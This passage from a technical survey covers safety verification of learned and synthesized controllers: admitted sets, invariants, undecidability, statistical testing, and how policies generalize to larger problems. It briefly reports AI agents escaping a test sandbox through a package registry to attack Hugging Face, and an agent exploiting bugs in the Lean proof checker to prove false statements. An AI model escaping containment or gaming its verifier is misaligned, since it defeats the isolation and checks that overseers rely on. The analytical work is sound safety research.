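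| Task | Lowest return | Middle return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntVel | −1.01 (CPQ) | 0.81 (FOCAL) | 0.89 (FISOR) |
| HalfCheetahVel | 0.43 (COptiDICE) | 0.89 (FISOR) | 0.95 (FOCAL) |
| BallCircle | 0.34 (FISOR) | 0.41 (LSPC) | 0.55 (FOCAL) |
| DroneCircle | 0.34 (LSPC) | 0.48 (FISOR) | 0.54 (FOCAL) |

A return of −1.01 is about as far below the worst episode in the data as the worst is below the best. The ranking of the methods also changes between tasks. FISOR beats FOCAL on AntVel but not on HalfCheetahVel, and it beats LSPC on DroneCircle but not on BallCircle.

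A measured cost of zero is much weaker than a proof. Each figure comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each, and a policy that incurs a cost in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of incurring none in 20 episodes.

Hu, Wang and colleagues found an equally wide range of returns on nine simulated driving tasks. All nine methods stayed within the cost limit on average, but their average returns ran from −0.05 to 0.71. Three of them used nearly the same share of the permitted cost, between 10% and 13%, but had returns of −0.05, 0.20 and 0.36.

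These figures depend on tuning as well as on the method. On the same driving tasks, BCQ-Lag averaged about 37 units of cost per episode in tests by Keswani and colleagues but about 6 in tests by Hu, Wang and colleagues, who chose the settings with the highest return among those that met the limit.

### The safe program closest to a neural network

An earlier experiment compared pairs of controllers that both had proofs of safety. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, started with a trained neural network $\pi$, which was too complex to verify, and looked for a simple program that behaved like it. In the notation used so far, they wanted

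$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in A_D^V} \; d(\pi, p),$$

where $A_D^V$ is the set of programs that the verifier can prove safe and $d$ measures how closely the program's actions match the network's. This is a ranking of admitted programs, but by resemblance instead of return.

For a pendulum that must stay upright, the program was a weighted sum of the angle and the turning speed, such as $-12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$. The search adjusts the two weights to imitate the network, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states. The verifier then looks for a function $E$ of the state with three properties:

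- $E$ is at most 0 in every start state.
- $E$ is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- $E$ never increases from one step to the next.

The condition $E \le 0$ is then an invariant, like the one in the proof for Scan, so no run can reach an unsafe state. Unlike VESPA's proofs, this one covers runs of any length.

If the verifier finds no such function, the search picks one start state, halves the region around it and tries again. Once it has a proof for that region, it looks for a start state that no proof covers and builds another program there. The final program uses the functions to choose which of its parts acts. For a stricter version of the pendulum task, the program needed three parts.

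The program can also serve as a shield for the network. The network chooses the action when the predicted next state is in the region the proof covers. Otherwise, the program takes over. In 1,000 pendulum runs, the network alone failed 60 times. With the shield it never failed, and the program took over 65 times in 5 million decisions.

Given an accurate model of the environment, the program alone and the shielded network are both provably safe. Zhu and colleagues compared how many steps each took, on average, to bring a system to a steady state:

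| Task | Shielded network | Program alone |
|---|---|---|
| DC motor | 11.9 | 12.2 |
| Quadcopter | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| CartPole | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 145.9 | 513.6 |

The program alone was slower than the shielded network on all 15 tasks in the study, taking 36% more steps on the median task and about 3.5 times as many on the worst. The shield added between 2% and 21% to the running time, so most of the network's advantage could be kept with little extra computation. The comparison does not show how many steps the shield added, because it leaves out the network without a shield. The number was probably small on the seven tasks where the program never took over. It could be larger on a task with an oscillator, where the program took over 93,703 times and about a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary.

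The programs' simple form probably explains much of their slowness, but resemblance to the network is also an imperfect measure of performance. Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which one policy differs from the network on only a tiny share of steps but earns no reward, because those steps are critical. Another policy differs on a much larger share and earns almost the maximum. VIPER therefore gives more weight to states where mistakes lose more reward. The measure that Zhu and colleagues used weights all safe states equally, so the safe program that most resembles the network may not perform best.

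## Does the safety proof still hold in the larger domain?

Suppose people will use a program on a larger domain $D'$ that contains its certified domain $D$. The program must then also be safe on the added inputs, so

$$A_{D'} \subseteq A_D.$$

Pairs, for example, is no longer in the admitted set when a row grows from 8 shelves to 9. A larger domain can even remove every program from the set. Suppose an arbiter can make one grant per step and must answer each request in the same step or the next. It can serve two clients by alternating between them, but no arbiter can answer three clients in time if they all send a request at once.

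A program that breaks the rule on some input in $D$ therefore also breaks it on $D'$, so a search for programs that are safe on $D'$ can exclude it. A program that passed on $D$ may still break the rule elsewhere in $D'$, so it needs a new check before its score on $D'$ counts. Suppose the top two programs that passed on $D$ score 9 and 7 on $D'$, and only the first breaks the rule there. Without a new check, the search picks the unsafe program instead of the one that scores 7.

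The number of programs that a verifier can *prove* safe does not always fall as the domain grows. A verifier that checks one size at a time may run out of memory long before $n = 1{,}000$, but the proof for Scan covers every $n$ in a few lines. A designer can look for a general proof like this, prove the rule up to some limit, or accept a program after testing it on a sample.

### Proofs for every size and proofs up to a limit

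*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* gives the example of a robot on a track that runs from position min to position max. At each step, the robot can stay or move one place left or right, and the wind may push it one further place either way. It must stay on the track and keep visiting both ends. The goal is a single controller for every track at least two units long. The method works in a loop:

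1. Use an existing synthesizer to build a separate controller for each of a few short tracks.
2. Merge these controllers into one program by replacing the parts that differ with expressions in min and max. For example, if the controller for a track ending at 5 contains a 4 where the controller for a track ending at 8 contains a 7, the merged program could use max − 1.
3. Propose an invariant, along with a measure of progress towards the next end of the track.
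4. Check the proof for all values of min and max at once. If it fails, add a track on which it fails to the list in stage 1 and start again.

The finished controller moves the robot toward one end at a time. When heading right, it first checks where the wind alone would take the robot. If that position is max − 1 or less, the robot moves one place right, which takes it no further than max. Otherwise the robot makes no move of its own, and the wind carries it to the end. The rule for heading left is the mirror image. The invariant is that the robot's position stays between min and max. Checking this takes one step of reasoning from an arbitrary position, however long the track is. Reaching both ends also requires the assumption that the wind does not always blow from the same side.

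The loop may run forever. No algorithm can solve this problem for every specification, even when the problem for each single track is solvable.

For a learned policy, a proof up to some limit is often the best available. The proofs in VESPA stop at 200 steps. König and colleagues round every bound outwards so that the computer's rounding errors cannot invalidate a "safe" verdict, but the verdict does not extend beyond step 200, and some CartPole trees that passed at ten steps failed later. Raising the limit can take a lot of computation. Marzari and colleagues note that, for exact methods, the worst-case computation needed to check even a single decision grows exponentially with the size of the neural network.

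Checking sizes only up to a limit is enough if the target domain stays within that limit. If no row in a warehouse has more than 1,024 shelves, checking every size from 1 to 1,024 is as good as a general proof, and it would show that Pairs fails at $n = 1$.

### What a safety proof takes for granted

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, point out that a safety statement is about every input and every number of steps, so no finite list of passed tests can prove it unless the list covers every case. An invariant can, as it did for Scan. Even then, the deployed system is safe only under four assumptions:

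- **The verifier accepts only valid proofs.** Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In 2026, the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several faults that could let it accept invalid proofs. An OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two ways of proving a false statement.
- **The axioms are consistent.** If a program breaks the rule on some input, running it on that input proves the violation. Axioms that also proved the program safe would contradict each other, so a safety statement proved from consistent axioms must be true.
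- **The formal rule means what people intended.** The sorting specification that accepts [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] fails this condition.
- **The model matches the deployed system.** The proof is about a mathematical description, and the real system may be able to do things that the description leaves out.

Many proofs can share the same verifier, axioms and definitions, but somebody has to compare the model with each deployed system separately. The assumption that the model matches the system is therefore the one most likely to fail when a program moves to a new setting. For example, if a warehouse removes shelf 40 for repair, the proof for Scan remains valid but does not cover what happens when the robot tries to open that shelf.

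Kang and Kim give the example of an incident in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got out through a package registry, which OpenAI had treated in its tests as a channel for downloading software. The agents could also make the registry send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment safe, but Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

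### Why no procedure admits exactly the safe programs

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. Suppose some procedure eventually accepted every safe program and never accepted an unsafe one. For any computation $C$, we could write a program that runs $C$ and performs the forbidden action if $C$ finishes. This program is safe exactly when $C$ never finishes, so the procedure would identify every computation that runs forever. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this, even with unlimited time.

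Even short, readable programs can be hard to judge. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so proving it safe means proving the conjecture. The program passed a million-step test. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

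For every sound procedure, we can also write a safe program that the procedure never accepts. The program searches for a certificate that would make the procedure accept it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the procedure would accept an unsafe program, so it would not be sound. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe but never accepted. This program is only slightly longer than the procedure's code.

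A time limit makes the question answerable, since a gatekeeper checking only the first $T$ steps can run the program for that long. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, and if the verdict arrives well before step $T$, the program has time to make it wrong. Finite memory does not help much either, because a machine with $m$ bits of memory can have as many as $2^m$ states, which is too many to check when $m$ is in the billions.

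Kang and Kim prove that an AI model that suggests possible violations changes only the order in which a verifier checks them. A search that always stops will still miss violations in infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. But these results concern procedures that must work for all programs, so they do not rule out proving a particular program safe. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system together with its proof instead of looking for a proof afterwards.

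### What a gatekeeper can still do

A gatekeeper does not have to accept every safe program. Let $O$ be the programs it must accept because users need them, and $G$ the programs it does accept. Pérez-Acle's condition for useful admission is

$$O \subseteq G \subseteq A_D.$$

The gatekeeper can reject any safe program outside $O$. If $O$ contains only programs that load a number and return it, a glance at the code is enough to check a program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, handles a larger set of programs and accepts only those it can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, each program comes with its own safety proof, so the gatekeeper only has to check the proof, not find one.

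A simple rule can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle listed every machine of a simple type with three, four or five states and accepted those that did not contain the forbidden action. This rule is sound, but it rejects safe machines that contain the action in a part they never reach. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

Fixed-length tests also get worse as programs grow. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. For unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a 32-step test missed 0.2% and a 128-step test missed none. Random programs that break the rule usually do so early, so moderately longer tests work well for them. But someone who wants to defeat the test can write a program that waits until the test is over before breaking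 the rule.

Another option is a learned classifier, which estimates from a program's features whether it is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) compares classifiers with sound verifiers for deciding which changes to an AI system to accept. In one example, the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the classifier may accept only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept at most 87 in a million safe ones. A verifier that can prove that half of the safe changes are safe would accept 500,000 in a million safe changes and no unsafe ones.

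That gap depends heavily on how far apart the curves are. With five standard deviations between them, the same formula lets the classifier accept about 60% of safe changes. But Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three systems. Separations that small favour the verifier, provided it can prove that a reasonable share of the safe changes are safe.

### How often does a sample miss a rare event?

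Where no proof is available, a designer may accept a program because it passed tests on a sample. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies this kind of acceptance for *code world models*, which are simulators that a language model writes as ordinary programs from a task description and some recorded runs. A planner tries out actions in the simulator to decide what to do in the real task. The simulator passes if it reproduces every recorded transition, predicting the right next state from each state and action. This is a test of accuracy, but the same calculation applies to a test for safety violations.

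Suppose an event occurs in a random run with probability $r$. One run misses it with probability $1 - r$, so $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability

$$\underbrace{(1 - r)(1 - r) \cdots (1 - r)}_{N \text{ times}} = (1 - r)^N.$$

If $r = 0.0024$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this is $0.9976^{1000}$, or about 9%. Getting it below 1% takes 1,917 runs. With 40 runs, the number in most of Aguilar Martín's experiments, it is 91%.

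Here $r$ is the probability that the event occurs during a whole run. If each run has 80 steps, 1,000 runs contain 80,000 transitions, but these are not 80,000 independent chances to see the event. Setting $N = 80{,}000$ in the formula would make the risk of missing the event look practically zero.

### A planner that drives into a wall

The figure of 0.0024 comes from a simulated cart that starts near position 0 and can drive left or right for 80 steps. It earns up to 0.3 points per step beyond position −6 on the left and up to 1 point per step beyond position 12 on the right. A wall blocks the larger reward, and a cart that hits it stops. When the cart drives at random, it reaches a wall at position 2 in 31.7% of runs but a wall at position 10 in only 0.24%.

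A simulator that omits the wall is exactly right everywhere else, so it passes any test whose runs never reach the wall. Requiring a closer match between prediction and reality does not help, because the two already match exactly in those runs.

With a correct simulator, the planner goes left and earns 17.77 points on average. Without the wall in its simulator, it drives right, hits the wall and stays there. At every step, the simulator predicts that the cart is about to pass through, so the planner keeps driving right. With the wall at position 8, it earns 0.02 points on average. It hit the wall in all 20 test episodes at each of the seven wall positions that Aguilar Martín tried, including position 10. An event that occurred in 0.24% of the random runs therefore occurred in every test episode when the planner used the simulator without the wall. The formula gives the chance that the test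 misses the event, not how often the event will occur in use.

Using a fresh sample for the final test reduces the risk but may not remove it. With the wall at position 8, $r$ is 0.0114, and there is a 63% chance that 40 runs all miss the wall. If the language model writes the simulator from 40 runs and the test uses another 40, the chance that all 80 miss it is $0.9886^{80}$, or about 40%.

Tests can provide evidence about states they did not visit if both the simulator and the real system change gradually from state to state. A large error in one state then comes with errors in nearby states, and some run is likely to visit one of them. A wall violates this assumption because the cart's speed drops to zero at a single point. Even for simulators that change gradually, the 40-run test could rule out an error as large as the wall's only in a region containing 1.9% of the planner's queries.

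### Can the language model work out the missing rule?

Aguilar Martín gave two versions of GPT-5.4 a description that left out the wall, along with 40 recorded runs. In 20 separate samples, no run reached the wall. All 20 resulting simulators omitted it, passed the test and sent the cart into the wall. Such a sample would be identical if there were no wall, so no method could have discovered it from the sample alone.

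When the sample did include the event, the results depended on the event's shape. On the cart and on a pendulum with a hard stop, the models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In four of the six failures, they also invented a second stop on the other side of the pendulum, where there were no recorded runs to contradict it.

In a two-dimensional task, a moving object froze whenever it was about to enter a region, a disc in some versions and a square in others. None of 156 attempts recovered the rule for the region. The language model most often wrote a threshold on one coordinate instead, as if the region were another wall.

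Lack of evidence explains only part of this failure. When the recorded contacts were spread widely around the disc, a three-line least-squares fit recovered the disc from every sample, while the language model recovered it from none. Once the prompt gave the region's shape and location, the model found the remaining constant in all 20 cases, so its difficulty was in working out the shape and location. Stronger models released since may do better on the disc, but they would still miss a wall that the sample contained no evidence of.

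Games can hide a rule in the same way. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) uses a board game in which a tie-break rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent planners. A simulator without the rule matched every sampled transition and was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited. But that planner won only 40.4% of its games, compared with 49.5% for a planner with the correct rules. In this game, adding examples of the rule did not lead the language models to include it.

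Sampling from competent play can expose such errors with little extra checking. For a game called Beacon, Aguilar Martín deliberately built a faulty model that lost every game. It made no errors in 8,156 checks based on 2,000 random games. Replacing one of those games with one played by a trusted planner produced 4 errors in 8,190 checks, enough to reject the model. This method requires a planner that already plays well under the true rules, which a designer in a new domain may not have.

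### Trading certainty for a larger region

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use sampled tests to extend a region that already has a mathematical certificate. They start with a simple controller and a set of start states from which it provably stays safe, according to a linear model of the robot. They then train a neural network and enlarge the region step by step:

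1. Train the network on some scenarios, each with a start state from the region and, in one version, random noise.
2. Test it on new random scenarios. If it breaks a safety limit or its return falls too far below the level it reached in training, add that scenario to the training set and train again.
3. When a network passes, stretch the region along one axis and repeat. If no network passes on the stretched region, go back to the last one that did and try another axis.

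The final region was 6.14 times the size of the certified one for a cart with a pole and 224.04 times for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The cart's state has 4 dimensions and the drone's has 12. If these are ratios of volume, the quantity the method tries to maximise, both regions grew by about 57% along the average axis.

The larger region comes with a different kind of guarantee:

| | Mathematical certificate | Statistical verification |
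|---|---|---|
| Start states | every state in the region | at most a 1% chance of failure from a random state, with 99% confidence |
| Time | unlimited | a fixed number of steps |
| Model of the robot | linear, with no disturbances | a full simulator |

The statistical guarantee uses the $(1 - r)^N$ rule in reverse. If a policy failed in more than 1% of scenarios, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing 459 in a row, because $0.99^{459}$ is just under 0.01. A fixed-size test would therefore require 459 straight passes. But the method retrains and tests again after each failure, which gives bad policies several chances to pass by luck. If 20 policies that each fail slightly more than 1% of the time took the fixed-size test, the chance that at least one would pass is about 18%.

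The permitted 1% of failures could also be concentrated where the drone usually starts. The drone's original certified region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a policy could fail everywhere in it and still meet the 1% limit. A drone that usually started there would then usually fail. Curcio and colleagues also tested their method on the original region and found no violations, which addresses this concern for that region, but other small parts of the enlarged region could have the same problem if the drone often starts in them.

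Safety can also decline as the domain grows. Curcio and colleagues tested four reinforcement learning methods on both regions, and all four failed more often on the larger one in both tasks. On the cart, the methods' failure rates ranged from 2.6% to 13.7% on the original region and from 7.1% to 20.2% on the larger one.

On the real drone, the controller with the mathematical certificate failed when a powerful fan disturbed its flight, while the statistically verified networks completed the course. The certificate was valid for the linear model, but the real drone in the wind did not match that model closely enough. Statistical verification depends on its simulator in the same way. Two networks that had passed verification on the drone's original region failed to complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator.

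## Does performance on small problems predict performance on larger ones?

A designer who knows which programs are safe in the target domain still needs scores from that domain to choose the best one. Often the only scores available come from the smaller problems used to build the candidates, and these can be misleading. In the shelves example, Scan beats Split at $n = 8$ but loses to it at $n = 1{,}024$.

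How much this matters depends on how often the larger problems come up. Suppose small problems make up a share $w$ of the target domain. One candidate leads by $a$ points on them and trails by $b$ points on the rest. It is the worse choice overall if

$$(1 - w)\,b > w\,a.$$

If a tenth of the problems are small, a 0.9-point lead on them adds no more to the overall average score than a 0.1-point lead on the rest.

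### The fastest driver crashes on new tracks

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) re-examined several experiments in which policies written as programs had seemed to handle new problems better than neural networks. One experiment used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Each policy learned to drive on one track and then had to complete laps on two new ones.

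| Track | Program | Fast neural driver | Cautious neural driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 |

The figures for the program and the fast driver come from a 2018 experiment in which Verma and colleagues trained each one three times. All three fast drivers crashed on every new track, and all three programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues added the cautious driver, a neural network whose reward gives less weight to speed.

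The cautious driver was hard to train. Only 13 of 30 runs learned to complete G-Track-1. Of those 13 drivers, 10 could also finish G-Track-2 and 9 could finish E-Road. On Aalborg, 4 of 15 runs learned to complete the track, and all four drivers also finished both new tracks. A driver that crashes has no lap time, so the cautious driver's times on new tracks include only the runs that finished.

Training times correctly predicted whether the program or the cautious driver would be faster on both new tracks. The prediction failed only for the driver that was fastest in training, which is the one a search for the fastest driver would pick.

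### From small grids to a 100-by-100 grid

Whereas the first experiment changed the track, a second changed mainly the size of the problem. Karel is a simulated robot that moves around a grid with walls and can pick up or put down markers. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, which searches for a Karel program with a high return. The paper compared LEAPS with neural networks on grids of 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 cells, and then on grids of 100 by 100. Rajabpour and colleagues added a small neural network to the comparison. Each table entry gives the average return on the small grid, then on the large one. The maximum is 1.

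| Task | LEAPS program | Network that gets the whole grid | Recurrent network, nearby cells only | Small network, nearby cells and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
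| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

In Maze, all four methods scored perfectly on the small grid, so their scores there did not distinguish them. On the large grid, two still scored perfectly and two almost always failed.

In Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every cell, the leader's return fell from 0.90 on the small grid to 0 on the large one. The small network then ranked first, but with a return of only 0.04. Taken at face value, these returns would still make the original leader the better choice if more than about 11% of the grids were small. Episodes on the large grid ended after 10,000 steps, about half the number needed to reach and pick up nearly 10,000 markers. Even a perfect policy would have run out of time, but that limit explains little of a fall to 0.04.

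The network that gets the whole grid has a fixed input size, so a network trained on a small grid cannot run on a larger one. For StairClimber and Maze, Trivedi and colleagues say they retrained it from scratch on the large grid. Unlike the other zeros, its zeros on these tasks therefore show that the training method failed at the larger size, rather than that a good small-grid policy stopped working. The program's drops in performance on TopOff and Harvester are better evidence of how well a policy carries over to a larger grid.

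Nobody proved any of these drivers or Karel policies safe, on either the training problems or the new ones. The results are therefore relevant to ranking programs by performance, but not to deciding which programs to accept as safe.

### Is it the program, or how the network was trained?

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the program's success to its structure. Climbing stairs means repeating the same four actions, so a loop that runs them until the robot reaches the goal works for a staircase of any length. A decision tree without loops scored 0.02 on the small StairClimber grid.

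Rajabpour and colleagues argue that the earlier comparisons also gave the programs and the networks different inputs. The Karel programs could sense only the cells around the robot, which is enough for a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall". A network that sees the whole grid can pick up on details that match the right action on small grids but not on large ones. Their small network had the same local view as the program, plus the robot's last action, which let it distinguish going up a staircase from going down. It kept a perfect score on four of the five tasks.

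The local view cannot be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network also had it and did badly. Rajabpour and colleagues think its more complex design made it harder to train. Tuning may also have helped the small network, since they tried 216 combinations of settings.

In TORCS, the suspected cause was the reward. If the car has speed $V$, points $\theta$ degrees away from the direction of the track and is a distance $d$ from the centre line, the reward at each step is

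$$V\,(\beta \cos\theta - |\sin\theta| - |d|).$$

The fast driver had $\beta = 1$ and the cautious one $\beta = 0.5$. For a car pointing straight ahead at $d = 0.3$, each unit of speed earns 0.7 with $\beta = 1$ but only 0.2 with $\beta = 0.5$, so the cautious driver gains little by going fast when it is off-centre. A driver that learns on a gentle track, where it never has to slow down, is likely to crash at a sharp turn. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs coped with new tracks mainly because they were slow, and that programs better optimised for the training track would crash too.

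The reported results support this only in part. On G-Track-1, the program was 16 seconds faster than the cautious driver, yet it finished both new tracks in every run, while 3 or 4 of the 13 cautious drivers failed on each. Speed on the training track was therefore not the only factor in whether a driver finished the new tracks, although the program was run only three times.

A parking task was harder for both kinds of policy. The gap between two parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. Neural networks got out of the space in 86% of training episodes and 18% of test episodes, while programs got out in 26% and 16%. The networks' lead shrank from 60 percentage points to 2, and which kind ranked first in the test depended on the measure. The networks had the higher average, but 2 of 30 programs succeeded from all 100 test positions and none of the 15 networks did.

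Rajabpour and colleagues also propose a task that should favour programs, a maze with wide corridors in which following a wall does not work and the robot has to remember where it has been. A language model wrote a program that uses breadth-first search, which explores all positions one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. The program solved every maze tested at 20 by 20 and at 100 by 100, while a recurrent network averaged 0.09 and 0.11. But the program could look up the position of every wall and of the goal, whereas the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only nearby cells. The comparison therefore seems to have the same kind of flaw they found in earlier ones. The program does still show why some policies work at every size. Breadth-first search finds a path in any finite maze that has one, and the argument for this does not depend on the maze's size.

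### Choosing policies on ever larger problems

If larger problems are available, a designer can score the candidates on them before choosing one. This is common in planning research. In one task, *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trains policies on problems with 1 to 9 balls, selects one using problems with 10, and tests it on problems with 12 to 50. But a policy that fails with 12 balls and one that still works with 50 may both succeed with 10.

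Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, let the selection problems grow for as long as the policy can handle them. They call this *dynamic validation*. Their policies are neural networks that learn to imitate an optimal planner on small problems, such as stacking a few blocks. The size of a problem is the number of objects in it. Training goes through the data many times, and each pass (an *epoch*) produces a slightly different policy. After each epoch, dynamic validation scores the current policy as follows:

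1. Start one size above the largest training problem.
2. Generate 10 random problems of that size. If no problem of that size exists, go on to the next size.
3. Run the policy on each problem, with a limit on the number of actions equal to three times the average length of the planner's solutions to the largest training problems.
4. Record the *coverage*, the share of the 10 problems that the policy solved.
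5. If coverage is below 30%, stop. Otherwise, increase the size by one and return to stage 2.

Dynamic validation scores each policy by summing its coverages, then selects the policy with the highest score over the whole of training. Suppose policy A has coverages of 100%, 90%, 60% and 20% at successive sizes, and policy B has 100%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Dynamic validation selects B, by 4.0 to 2.7, although A would score higher on a test with only the first two sizes, by 1.9 to 1.8.

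To generate a problem of an exact size, the method uses a solver to list up to 100 combinations of parameters that give the right number of objects, then picks one at random. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches, a problem with $v_1$ children, $v_2$ trays and $v_3$ sandwiches contains $3v_1 + v_2 + v_3 + 3$ objects, and there must be at least as many sandwiches as children. For example, two children, two trays and four sandwiches give a size of 15.

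Gros and colleagues compared three rules for selecting a policy in nine planning domains. The first used how closely the network's predictions matched the planner's solutions on a fixed set of problems somewhat larger than the training ones. The second used coverage on that same set, and the third used dynamic validation. In each domain, they applied all three rules to the same training run, so any difference between the chosen policies comes only from the selection rule. The table shows the largest size each chosen policy reached before its coverage stayed below the threshold.

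| Domain | Fixed set, match with planner | Fixed set, coverage | Dynamic validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Ferry | 107 | 57 | 148 |
| Satellite | 25 | 27 | 32 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 67 | 54 | 95 |
| Rovers | 15 | 27 | 32 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Visitall | 64 | 196 | 484 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |

Dynamic validation chose the best policy in all nine domains. Compared with the better of the other two rules, it raised the largest size by 5% in Blocksworld and by 147% in Visitall, with a median of 42%. The figure for Ferry is too low because Gros and colleagues stopped that test early while the policy was still doing well. The chosen policies' solutions were also at least as short as the others' in every domain except Satellite.

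The policies chosen by the two fixed-set rules performed similarly in only three domains (Satellite, Childsnack and Logistics). Matching the planner led to the better policy in four domains, and coverage did in five, so a designer limited to a fixed set would not know which rule to trust.

Dynamic validation took about eight times as long as measuring coverage on the fixed set, although this extra time is needed only during training. Part of the gain may also come from using more problems, since dynamic validation used ten of each size and the fixed set had four. The stopping rule can also underrate a policy that is weak at only one size. If a policy failed at 21 objects but worked from 22 to 100, its score would not include the larger sizes.

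Dynamic validation is useful because it tests policies on larger problems during selection, not because it makes small problems better predictors of performance on large ones. The largest problems it reached during selection were often close to the largest that the chosen policy could solve in the final test, so little extrapolation was needed. It requires a way to generate larger problems and a way to tell whether the policy succeeded without already having a solution.

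### What better selection cannot supply

A selection rule can only choose among the policies that training produces. In a follow-up also titled *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) used dynamic validation throughout and changed the training. For each available action, their network estimates how many steps the task will take if the policy starts with that action. The policy picks the action with the lowest estimate.

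Trained in the obvious way, on only the planner's own actions, the network was accurate on its training data but failed on larger problems. In Blocksworld it got no further than 5 blocks. It learned that a state was, say, 10 steps from the goal and gave nearly the same estimate for every action there, so its choices were close to random. Müller and colleagues added a penalty whenever the estimate for an action the planner did not take was less than one step above the length of the planner's own solution. In the example, those actions should get at least 11. The limit rose from 5 to 54 in Blocksworld and from 256 to 961 in Visitall. This fault, which was not visible in the low error on small problems, affected performance on larger ones far more than the choice of epoch did.

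Problems also vary in ways other than size. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*, point out that policies meant for a whole domain tend to differ in which of its problems they handle well. In Blocksworld, for example, a user may care only about problems that end with all the blocks in one tower. In their system, a language model writes a program that generates problems of the requested kind, and separate checks discard any that break the domain's rules. This makes it easier to test policies on the problems that will occur in practice.

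For physical robots, a simulator can serve as the problem generator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares success rates predicted by a video-generating model with those of real robots in unfamiliar scenes. The two were strongly correlated, especially when the background changed or distracting objects appeared. All the policies had low success rates when handling unfamiliar objects, so it was harder to tell which was best. Harvester has the same problem on the large grid, because even a test on the target domain cannot rank the candidates when they all fail.

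### When nobody knows the right answers

A designer can judge a planning policy by whether it reaches the goal, but for many other programs, nobody knows the right output for a large input. Running time is still easy to measure, because it doesn't require a known output. Correctness is harder to judge, because the designer may have only a few small examples with known outputs and many programs that fit all of them.

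Passing a few tests is stronger evidence that an ordinary program is always right than that a language-model prompt is. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples*, measured 700 ordinary programs and 700 prompts on the same 70 tasks. Most of the ordinary programs were right either always or never, while many prompts were right most of the time. A program with success rate $\theta$ passes three random tests with probability $\theta^3$, so three passes rule out most programs that are usually wrong but few that are usually right.

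Suppose half of all ordinary programs are perfect, 10% are right half of the time and the rest always fail. After three passes, the chance that a program is perfect is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3} \approx 98\%.$$

If instead 20% of prompts are perfect, 60% are right nine times out of ten and 20% are right half the time, the same calculation gives about 30%. Both figures are for new inputs of the same kind as the tests. A program can be perfect on every small input and fail on every large one, as Eight nearly does when the row has many more than 8 shelves.

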